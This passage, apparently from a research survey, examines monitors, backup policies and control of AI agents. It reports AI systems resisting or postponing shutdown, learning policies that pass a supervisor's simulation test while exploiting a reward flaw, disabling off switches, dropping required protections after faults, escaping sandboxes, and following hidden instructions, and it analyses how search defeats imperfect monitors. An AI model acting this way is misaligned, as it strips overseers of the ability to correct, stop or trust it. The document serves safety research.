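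The rule also permits the system to stop halfway through the undo. A monitor that enforces the rule can keep the system from doing anything else until the undo is complete, but can't make the system complete it.

### The undecidability argument

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. The argument starts from the halting problem: Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

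Suppose we had a perfect harm detector, a program that always correctly determines whether another program will harm people. For any harmless program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm if and only if P halts. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it can't exist.

For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the customer database when it finds one. To predict whether this program is harmful, a monitor would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists.

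The proof is correct, but containment doesn't require a perfect detector. A monitor can return "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and refuse to run any program it can't prove safe. It could spend a minute looking for a proof that the Goldbach program is harmless, find none, and refuse to run it. Such a monitor never approves a harmful program as long as its proofs are right. Turing's theorem implies that it will also refuse some harmless ones.

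Basin and colleagues call enforcement *sound* if it stops every run that breaks the rule, and *transparent* if it never stops a run that complies. The undecidability argument shows that no monitor can be both for every program, and the cautious monitor is sound but not transparent. Schneider describes the same trade-off. Making an enforceable rule stricter never leads to a violation of the original, but the strictest rule forbids everything. Undecidability therefore limits how permissive a safe monitor can be, but doesn't rule out safety.

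The monitor may refuse less harmless work if it doesn't have to find the proof itself. Schneider describes *proof-carrying code*, in which a program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the rule. The monitor then only has to check the proof, which a machine can do before running the program.

The monitor may not need to predict anything. It can let the Goldbach program search indefinitely and block the command that deletes the database if the program issues it. The timer on Sha's fast sorting program similarly avoids prediction. Blocking works only if the monitor can recognise the harmful step and prevent it, which is much easier for a delete command than for a misleading email.

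Refusing to run a program also has to be safe, and it isn't if the program was going to reopen the shop's checkout. The reply to Alfonseca and colleagues therefore depends on having a default action already shown to be safe, and in many software tasks, finding one is the hard part.

### Which limits apply to a finite system?

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A computer with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible states. If it runs for more than 2^b steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. In principle, somebody could therefore work out in advance whether any program on a real computer stops. But a single kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states, so a monitor would still have to refuse many programs that it lacked the time to check.

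The negative theorem about mentors also depends on the number of sections growing without limit. With 10,000 sections and a million rounds, an agent that knew where the sections were could avoid all mistakes by asking once in each, which is only 1% of rounds. A real agent with a limited range of familiar tasks might manage something similar, but it would have to keep asking if new kinds of situation kept appearing.

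Other limits come from missing information or missing control, so they apply to even the smallest systems. The trap needs only two buttons, a secret can leak through a choice between two emails, and no monitor, however large, can stop a clock. More computing power doesn't remove any of these limits, but better access sometimes can. For example, an operator who can run a second copy of the agent with a different entry in the customer's file can check whether the two emails differ. The same method would solve the two-button problem, but only if the operator has a spare machine that can be destroyed in the test.

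## What changes when the agent is more capable than its backup?

The safety-filter theorem holds for any task policy, so in principle its guarantee does not depend on how capable the agent is. However, the proof requires a monitor that never wrongly judges an action to be recoverable. Real monitors sometimes make this mistake, and a more capable agent is more likely to come across the actions they misjudge, even if nobody designed it to look for them.

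### Many candidates, one imperfect monitor

Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of unsafe actions. If an agent comes up with 1,000 different unsafe actions and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

This matters even if the agent isn't hostile. Suppose the agent ranks possible actions by how much they would earn and carries out the highest-ranked one that passes the monitor's check, and the monitor catches 99.9% of unsafe actions. If 1,000 unsafe shortcuts rank above the best safe action, the monitor will miss at least one in 63% of cases, and the agent will then take an unsafe shortcut. If a weaker agent had thought of only ten of those shortcuts, this would happen in about 1% of cases.

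These figures depend heavily on the monitor's errors being independent. If the 1,000 candidates are ten ideas in 100 wordings each, and the monitor judges every wording of an idea alike, there are only ten separate chances of an error, and the 63% falls to about 1%. If the monitor judges all 1,000 alike, it falls to 0.1%. Dependence can also raise the figure. A monitor that skips one randomly chosen candidate in every batch of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of missing any given one, but it always lets one unsafe action through. A miss rate of 0.1% per candidate is therefore compatible with anything from a 0.1% to a 100% chance that at least one unsafe action gets through.

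Errors that occur together also tend to repeat. If the monitor accepts one of 100 wordings of a harmful idea, it accepts the other 99 too, so it may fail again.

The miss rate is also an average over the actions in a particular test, and a search for high-earning actions can find ones the test didn't include. Even on the test itself, current monitors can miss far more than 0.1% of unrecoverable actions. ReGuard's monitor missed 44% of them in its driving test. At that rate, it would have a 69% chance of missing at least one of two independent unrecoverable candidates.

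An operator can limit the agent's search for actions that the backup will allow by stopping the agent after, say, ten refusals. This helps less if the agent has already learned which actions pass during training, where it can get feedback on millions of actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned from such feedback to defeat a trained action filter.

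### Learning while a backup intervenes

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to get more reward. If a backup takes over during training, the agent learns from that too. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a method in which a person cancels dangerous actions and the agent receives a penalty for each one. Over time, the agent learns to avoid the actions that the person would have cancelled, as the designers intend. But it could also reduce its penalties by keeping the person from intervening.

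Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning algorithms that neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. In their model, the agent's actions follow the mixture

θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + [1 − θ I(h)] π(a | h).

Here h is the history so far and π is the agent's own policy. The function I(h), between 0 and 1, determines whether an interruption should begin, and π_INT chooses the actions during it. The number θ, also between 0 and 1, scales the chance that the interruption happens. In a backup architecture, the monitor supplies I and the recovery policy is π_INT. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies the scheme to drones and adds a rule for handing control back.

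Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is already safely interruptible, and that a small change makes another one, Sarsa, safely interruptible as well. Both algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state. They differ in how they value the next state:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually came next.

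Suppose a robot earns 10 points for walking past a supervisor, but the supervisor stops it half the time, and then it earns nothing. It can instead take a detour to disable its off switch and earn 8 points for certain. Sarsa averages over what happened, so it values the direct route at 5 points and learns to disable the switch. Q-learning values the direct route at 10 points, because the best action in front of the supervisor is to keep walking, so it leaves the switch alone. Its estimate stays at 10 however often the supervisor stops the robot.

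According to *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the general idea behind such results is that after an interruption, the algorithm should update as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. The robot would then record 10 points each time the supervisor stopped it.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt extend this analysis to other kinds of override. Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount for later rewards. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function,

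P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this is simply the probability π(a | s) that the policy picks a. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network or tries it out in a simulation before allowing it to act.

An agent can reduce the cost of overrides in two ways. It can change its surroundings, for example by disabling a switch, or it can change its policy so that the supervisor has less reason to intervene. Whether it learns to do either depends on the training algorithm:

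| Algorithm | What it learns from | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action, even if an override would prevent it | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action that the agent's own policy would pick | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that actually took place | Changes its surroundings to avoid later overrides, but ignores an override of the current action |
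| Evolution strategies | The total reward of each complete policy | Uses both ways of avoiding them |

To test this, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which an agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and can either do it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent is about to do the task in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the environment sends the agent to the place it didn't choose.

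Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor caught them every time. Under the rules, this works out to an average of −2.6 points. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by exploiting the flaw in the simulation, averaging 0.6 points. Evolution strategies produced a policy that did the work properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. This policy averages 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 for an agent that always does the work properly. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs.

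Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms that earned the least reward may be the best ones to have, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward has a flaw. With evolution strategies, the supervisor's test detects no problem, because training in effect searched for and found a policy that would pass it.

However, an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions does not distinguish a supervisor's override from damage to its own controls. Two other small environments tested this. In one, the agent could disable an off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later moves largely random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. Designers can sometimes separate the two cases by treating the whisky as part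 of the environment instead of as a change to the agent's actions.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A backup that always blocks a fatal action makes this impossible. Setting θ below 1 would sometimes let the action through, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a shop's only customer database.

### Do language models accept an interruption?

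The closest work on language models concerns a different kind of modification. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, study agents that advise a group on logic puzzles. An agent may suggest turning over certain cards, and the group may interpret this differently and turn over others. Nath and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, ignores such changes, as Q-learning does. In their simulations, groups reached correct answers more often when the agent was trained to allow for reinterpretation.

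This doesn't show how a model would respond to a backup, because a misunderstood suggestion is different from a blocked command. Developers also train many agents by rewarding the outcome of a whole attempt at a task. That is probably closer to evolution strategies, because it reinforces any behavior that raises the total reward, including behavior that leads to fewer interventions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a language-model agent while a backup overrides its actions, so this is a guess.

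There is better evidence on how finished models respond to a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted a stop request into recorded sessions of agents working on programming tasks and had seven models continue from there. The models could check a signature to see whether the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models didn't comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of responses in the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, reached 11.7% in one set, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, two of the strongest models in the test, never exceeded 0.3%.

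In sessions from real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the shutdown request was genuine. Most of the non-compliant responses in these sessions asked to postpone the shutdown or refused it, often explaining that the task came first. Even postponement can defeat a backup that has a deadline. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) acknowledges a similar gap in its definition of shutdown, which an agent can satisfy even if it resists for a while before stopping.

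Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Models that stopped more readily also obeyed fake requests more often. When Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. A backup should therefore not rely on asking the agent to stop, but can instead cut its access to tools, which doesn't require its agreement.

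In an earlier experiment, the models that resisted shutdown were the most capable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad also reports that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down.

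These results suggest that clear instructions matter more than capability for current models. But all the tasks were harmless, and the models may have recognised some of them as tests.

### When an agent has a reason to allow a takeover

Instructions may be less reliable if stopping would cost the agent something it is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would want to keep its off switch working. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U for certain. It can

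- act at once without giving the human a say, which is worth U
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The incentive to wait is

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and p(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U.

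Suppose an agent at the furniture shop wants to order a new line of chairs. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner will gain £100 and a 30% chance that she will lose £60, so ordering at once is worth £52 on average. If the owner knows whether the order would lose money and stops the agent only when it would, waiting is worth 70% of £100, or £70. Leaving the decision to her is therefore worth £18 more on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, this difference, Δ, is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm the human.

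This result weakens as the agent becomes better informed. Suppose the owner judges correctly with probability q in either case. The agent that is 70% sure should wait only if q is above about 80%. An agent that is 95% sure would earn £92 on average by ordering at once, so it should wait only if q is above about 97%. An agent that is certain has no reason to accept a decision from anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

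Designers could make the agent less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent that is too uncertain asks so often that it is no longer useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human can make mistakes, some uncertainty is necessary for the robot to keep its off switch, but doesn't claim that it is enough.

The same reasoning applies to an automatic monitor. If its interventions were unrelated to U, the agent would learn nothing by waiting, and some other option would always be at least as good. Frequent false alarms therefore give even a cooperative agent a reason to bypass the monitor.

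The main objection is that the game assumes the robot is trying to serve the human. Simplex is attractive because it doesn't need that assumption. If designers have to trust the agent's goals before they can trust it to leave the backup alone, the backup no longer protects them from an agent with bad goals.

Thorstad thinks others have exaggerated this worry. He examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that under certain conditions an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and that an agent can want to continue in general and still want to stop when asked. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. This is a good reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable, but it doesn't help a designer who can't check whether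 a particular agent cares about such requests.

Some researchers try to remove the incentive without relying on the agent's concern for people. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one small grid world, an agent can collect both coins only by pressing a button that extends its run from two steps to five. The trained agent chooses each length equally often and collects what it can in the time it has. Thorstad objects that it would still choose the short run half the time even if the longer one offered a thousand coins, so the loss of performance has no upper limit.

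### The competence gap

Even with a willing agent, a second problem remains because the backup has to cope with whatever situation the agent has created. Suppose a club player has to take over a chess game whenever a grandmaster stops playing. The grandmaster may enter a complicated position in which only one sequence of ten precise moves avoids defeat. The position is safe for the grandmaster, but the club player will probably lose. In the terms of the car example, the position is inside the safe set but outside the fallback-safe set.

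The game can still be safe if a monitor keeps the grandmaster to positions that the club player can hold. The Boeing 777's two controllers work on this principle. But this restriction gives up some of the benefit of the grandmaster's skill. The monitor must also recognise which positions the club player can hold, which may itself require a grandmaster's skill when the position is complicated.

The original Simplex could use a simple backup because keeping a pendulum upright takes much less skill than controlling it well. Some software tasks have a similar gap between doing a job and checking or stopping it, and others don't:

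| Task | Checking the result | Stopping and repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | Compare each item with the next, and make sure that none is missing or new | Run a slower program that somebody has proved correct |
| Prove a theorem | Check each line of a formal proof | Discard the proof |
| Trade shares | Compare the position with a limit | Blocking new orders is easy, but selling a large position well takes a skilled trader |
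| Rewrite a shop's stock program | Run tests, which cover only the faults that somebody thought of | Restore the old version, if it can still read the new data |
| Negotiate a supply contract | Anyone can read the price, but spotting a harmful clause may take a good lawyer | Walk away before signing; afterwards, the other side has to agree |

The first two tasks are the most favourable for a backup. In both, a weak monitor can control a strong agent because the check is complete and doesn't depend on how the agent found its answer. The check does have to be complete. If the sorting monitor tested only the order of the items, an empty list would pass, and a program that searched for the quickest acceptable output would soon find it.

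For share trading, a simple limit prevents the largest losses without understanding the agent's strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that recovery policies are especially useful when the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is easier to recognise than the best policy. A spending limit or a ban on deleting files draws such a boundary, but a rule against signing contracts that will hurt the business does not.

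Repairing an agent's work can take more skill than checking it. Suppose an agent reorganises a shop's stock records to save space, and a fault appears a month later. A backup built only for the old format can stop the agent, but it can't identify which entries are wrong. To repair them, it may need to understand the new system almost as well as the agent that designed it.

Where refusing an action is safe, a monitor can refuse any action it can't interpret. But as the agent improves, each refusal will cost the operator more money, so the commercial pressure to relax this rule will grow.

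### Could a more capable model guard itself?

The backup can improve along with the agent, so the gap isn't inevitable. Bajcsy and Fisac hope for systems that people can trust because of their sophistication "and not in spite of it". A developer could build the monitor and the recovery policy from the same model as the agent. The backup would also have a narrower job, since it only has to keep the system safe. The operator could give it more time to evaluate each important action.

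The shopping test gives some support for this, since GPT-4o matched ReGuard there without special training. A capable monitor could also allow actions that a simple one has to refuse, so the shop would benefit from more of the agent's skill.

If the agent and its monitor are copies of the same model, both may make the same mistake. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action in one case out of 100 because it misjudges the consequences. A monitor that independently misses 0.1% of such actions would let one through in 100,000 cases. If the monitor shares the agent's misjudgement half the time, it would let one through in about 200 cases. Testing the monitor on harmful actions written by people could miss this problem completely, because those actions don't come from the agent's own errors.

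With a capable backup, engineers also lose the reason for using a simple one, which is that they can establish where it succeeds. Statistical tests are a weak substitute because an agent that keeps finding new strategies will keep reaching situations that the tests didn't cover.

Bajcsy and Fisac also add a security condition that nobody should be able to remove or alter the safety mechanism without permission. The theorem assumes this, because it treats the monitor as a fixed function that no action can change. In software, the monitor is another program, and the agents in the 2026 incidents gained administrator access to systems that were supposed to contain them. Greater capability could therefore make this assumption less likely to hold, even as it improves the monitor's predictions.

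### Who has been on the other side of the tests?

Most published experiments on shielding, the practice of blocking a learner's unsafe actions, use agents that pose little challenge to the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its shields on small grids, where an agent must avoid an opponent or cross slippery ground without falling into lava. The software computes the shield before training starts, and shielded agents learn quickly with few accidents. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as new data arrive, and uses Q-learning agents. According to Langlois and Everitt's analysis, standard Q-learning doesn't learn to work around overrides, so it is a mild test of a shield.

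Tests with language models have other limits. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) propose an interceptor modelled on Simplex. They studied seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on only four tasks. In one task, agents refused a request to delete a patient's record "just for fun", then opened the file and tried to delete it in later turns. The interceptor would have caught the violations they observed without blocking the harmless task, but they tested this only on recorded runs.

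*RePolicy* (2026) trains a much smaller model, with four billion parameters, to judge whether agents follow written safety policies. It too uses recorded or artificial runs, and its developers advise against relying on it alone when the stakes are high.

A recording can show whether a monitor would have blocked a particular action, but not what the agent would have tried next. To measure the effect of an agent's search for actions the monitor will allow, researchers would have to let a strong agent continue after each refusal, count the different actions it proposes, and check whether the monitor misses them at the same rate as in ordinary tests.

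## What can supply the conditions that a backup policy lacks?

A backup can stop a car because engineers know what counts as a crash, how the brakes behave, and how much time is left. A backup for an agent that pays invoices or edits live systems has few of these advantages, but the people who deploy the agent can create some of them. They can delay actions before they take effect, ask someone else to judge them, keep security checks in force while the agent recovers from a fault, or calculate how likely an action is to do harm.

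### Holding a payment for an hour

Suppose the furniture shop's agent pays a forged £3,000 invoice that carries a thief's account number at 10:00. The shop can't get the money back without somebody else's help if the bank sends it at once, but if the bank holds the payment until 11:00, the shop can cancel it alone before then and restore its full balance.

The hold raises T, the time before the harm happens, from zero to 60 minutes. Suppose a program compares new account numbers with earlier invoices every 15 minutes, so it flags the payment by 10:15. If the owner responds within 25 minutes and needs another ten to phone the printer, she cancels the payment by 10:50. If she is in a meeting until 11:05, the thief gets the money. The shop can remove this risk by keeping every flagged payment on hold until somebody responds to the alert. A slow response then no longer lets the theft through,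 but a false alarm could leave an honest supplier waiting all day.

How long the hold should last depends on how quickly mistakes come to light. Suppose the shop needs 20 minutes to cancel a payment after noticing a problem, and the time until somebody notices follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m minutes. A one-hour hold then stops a share

1 − e^(−40/m)

of the bad payments. If mistakes come to light after an hour on average, that is 49%, and a hold of a full day would stop nearly all of them. If they come to light after two weeks on average, because nobody looks before the monthly accounts, the one-hour hold stops 0.2% and the full day only 7%. Delay is therefore worth little unless something checks the payments while they wait.

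The hold also has to cover whatever depends on the payment. If the agent tells a supplier at 10:01 that the money is on its way, the supplier may start work before 11:00, and cancelling the payment would then hurt the supplier.

The drawback is that every payment arrives an hour late. Sometimes the payment is itself the recovery, such as a deposit that keeps a delivery slot from lapsing at 10:30. The shop could exempt urgent payments from the delay, but then a forged invoice that looked urgent would also be exempt.

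### Sandboxes and limited permissions

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. If the agent rewrites a copy of the shop's stock program there, the recovery policy can delete the copy. Deletion works from every state the agent can reach inside the sandbox, so the fallback-safe set is easy to identify again. Most of the remaining risk comes when somebody copies the new program to the live shop.

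*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a less restrictive arrangement for an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. The agent may read the vehicles' sensor data and run simulations freely, but it can send only reversible commands with capped settings. When a vehicle reports overheating, the agent proposes an explanation and tests it in a simulation of the vehicle. If the predicted risk is too high, a supervising program authorises a temporary limit on the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the system sends no command and calls a person.

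Nowaczyk uses this agent to illustrate how the parts fit together and gives no failure rate. Doing nothing may be the wrong response to an overheating battery, so the vehicle still needs its own protection.

Limits of this kind don't work if agents can get around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, but they had found a way to the internet. The limits also rule out much of the work that makes agents attractive. A sandbox can include programs and databases but not customers, so an agent that negotiates contracts can do little inside one.

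### How carefully do people check frequent requests?

An operator can require a person's approval for actions that have to reach the outside world. The person supplies the judgement about what counts as harm and the prediction of what the action will do, both of which the monitor lacks. Nothing happens until the person answers, which is safe if the delay does no harm.

The main limit on human review is the reviewer's attention. The replay of recorded runs discussed earlier produced about 1.6 approval requests per normal run. At that rate, a business with 200 runs a day would get 320 requests, which would take two hours and 40 minutes to review at 30 seconds each. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would see a harmful one about every three days, or about 117 a year. A reviewer who catches 90% of them would miss about 12 a year. If the reviewer's attention slips and the catch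 rate falls to 50%, the number missed rises to about 58.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) assumes that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour become careless. Sufi's batch approval of an AI system's reversibility ratings fits that assumption but doesn't show how common the problem is. A reviewer can also misjudge something they have looked into, as OpenAI's staff did with the alert before the attack on Hugging Face.

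An operator can measure how often a reviewer approves dangerous requests by mixing realistic but harmless imitations into the queue and counting the approvals. Without this measurement, an operator who requires a person to approve every irreversible action knows little about how many bad ones get through. The asking-for-help theorems also assume that the mentor follows the same policy throughout, which isn't true of a reviewer who tires.

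### A panel of models as the reviewer

He and Yu replace the person with several language models. Their examples come from cloud computing, where agents manage servers and databases. In one, an agent trying to fix a database that keeps timing out opens it to the whole internet. In another, an agent that needs disk space deletes a folder named "active", which holds the only usable backups. Both commands are correctly written and within the agent's permissions, so a check on syntax or permissions lets them through.

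Under their scheme, the agent submits its proposed change with a signed record of what it looked at and its reasons. The system sends this to a panel of models from different families, each with a role such as security auditor or database administrator. The reviewing models can read data but can't change anything. Each votes for or against, and the system weights the votes by how reliable each reviewer has been. Riskier changes need more support, and some roles have a veto. A separate gate carries out the change only if it can verify the signed votes.

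He and Yu tested this on 500 scenarios. A single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%, with a typical delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds per decision. These figures exclude the scenarios that He and Yu classed as ambiguous, where an operator would most want a second opinion.

The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If one model wrongly approves a share p of unsafe changes and the errors of two such models have correlation ρ, both approve

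p² + ρp(1 − p)

of them. With p = 18.5%, that is 3.4% if the errors are independent, 11% if ρ is 0.5, and still 18.5% if the models always err together. He and Yu therefore treat models from the same family as highly correlated unless there is evidence that they aren't. An attacker can also create a shared error, by hiding instructions in a log that every reviewer has to read.

### Protections that disappear during a recovery

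Approval doesn't help if the agent drops the approval step when something goes wrong. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information, confirm that it is authorised to share it, and then upload it. If the scanner is down, the agent may look for another way to finish the job and upload the report unscanned. The user gets the upload they asked for, so nothing looks wrong. An attacker can cause this without giving the agent any instructions, for example by using up a request limit that the scanner shares with other programs.

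Ma and colleagues ran seven language models on 12 tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying a database. Each task had a required protection, such as keeping a copy of a file before editing it. In some runs they made a randomly chosen operation fail, and in others they made the protection itself fail:

| | No faults | Random faults | Targeted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
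| Runs that lost a protection for any reason | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Runs that dropped a protection after a fault | – | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |

The gap between 9 and 41 is partly because the two kinds of fault reached different shares of runs. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test that measured only completion would have counted those 39 as successes.

The first column is at least as worrying, because a third of the runs lost a protection even though nothing had failed. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it had worked without a protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. Five of the seven models belong to series first released in 2024 or 2025, so the rates may differ for the newest agents.

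Telling the agent that its protection was missing did not reliably stop it from going ahead. In a second experiment with 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied how often the protection failed and what the agent learned about the failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protection could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. In 68 runs across the models, the agent went ahead unprotected even after a trustworthy check had shown that the protection was missing.

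### How ARGUS rechecks conditions at the moment of effect

Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS to keep these protections in force. It lets the agent change its plan but not the conditions attached to each effect:

1. **Contract.** The operator writes down in advance which conditions each type of effect requires. An upload, for example, requires a scan and an authorisation. Failed tools and new plans don't change this list.
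2. **Evidence.** ARGUS records which conditions hold, and ties each record to the exact contents of the file and its destination. If the agent changes the file after the scan, the scan no longer counts. If the scanner fails, an authorisation that the agent already has remains valid.
3. **Trial run.** The agent can propose another route, and ARGUS tries it on copies of the files. Copying a file and then editing it passes, but editing it first and then copying it fails, because the copy no longer holds the original text.
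4. **Recheck.** Immediately before each real step, ARGUS reads the current state again and checks every condition. If they all hold, a trusted component carries out the step. Otherwise, ARGUS stops the remaining steps and reports what the agent has already done.

In symbols, let O(P, a, s) be the conditions that contract P attaches to action a in state s, and let E be the current evidence. The unmet conditions are

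U = {o in O(P, a, s) : E does not show that o holds in s},

and ARGUS allows the action only if U is empty.

The recheck is there because a plan can become unsafe after it passes, for example if a manager withdraws the authorisation. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 operations that relied on outdated authority. A version of ARGUS that looked up the current authorisation rejected all of them, while a version without that lookup rejected none. In a simulated payment, the approval lapsed when the fee rose from 20 to 21, although 21 was still within the permitted limit.

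In a separate test of 864 runs, Ma and colleagues compared agents without ARGUS, agents that ARGUS only blocked, and agents that ARGUS blocked and then told how to meet the missing condition. All 97 violations occurred without ARGUS, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with it.

Blocking alone often left the work unfinished. When the protection failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with both blocking and guidance. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus improved less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the guidance rather than the trial runs, since ARGUS approved only 23 complete plans in the whole test.

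If the runs were independent, zero violations in 576 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. But Ma and colleagues point out that a gate should score zero if every action passes through it, so the result shows that the gate worked in a test environment where the researchers controlled all the routes. In a real company, an agent might find a tool that nobody has connected to ARGUS, and ARGUS's guarantees don't cover such tools. The guarantees also require that nothing can change between the final check and the action, which is hard to ensure when the action happens on another company's computers.

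The contract must also contain the right conditions. In the shop's database migration, a contract could state that the checkout may open only while all four servers use the same database. ARGUS would then prevent customers from spending their credit twice, provided somebody had anticipated that danger. ARGUS wouldn't stop the email that prices a £450 table at £45 if the contract required only a scan and an authorisation.

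ARGUS also doesn't bring the system to a safe state. If a condition fails after the second server has moved to the new database, ARGUS stops, and the checkout stays closed. A recovery policy still has to bring the system to safety, although ARGUS can check that policy's steps too.

### Proving safety against an explicit world model

A contract lists conditions for particular actions. A more ambitious approach is to describe how the world responds to any action and calculate whether harm will follow. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs with three parts:

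- a *world model*, which here includes its own uncertainty
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification sets a limit on the risk that a sequence could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The machine makes a sequence only if the verifier can show that the risk is below the limit.

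A safety proof depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the guarantee weakens as plans get longer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI run only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier renews its permission. Each proof then has to cover fewer steps.

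The proposed system would also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and disable the AI if it finds any. Since switching off isn't always safe, the proposal calls for a trustworthy backup. A world model can therefore supply the predictions a monitor needs, but the design still requires a recovery policy.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model or specification for an open-ended domain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They write that specifications get harder as AI systems work in more general settings, and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure might track harm well in ordinary use but fail to once a capable AI searches for actions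 that score well on it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the most advanced systems.

Yu's (2026) survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory and the way it carries out decisions.

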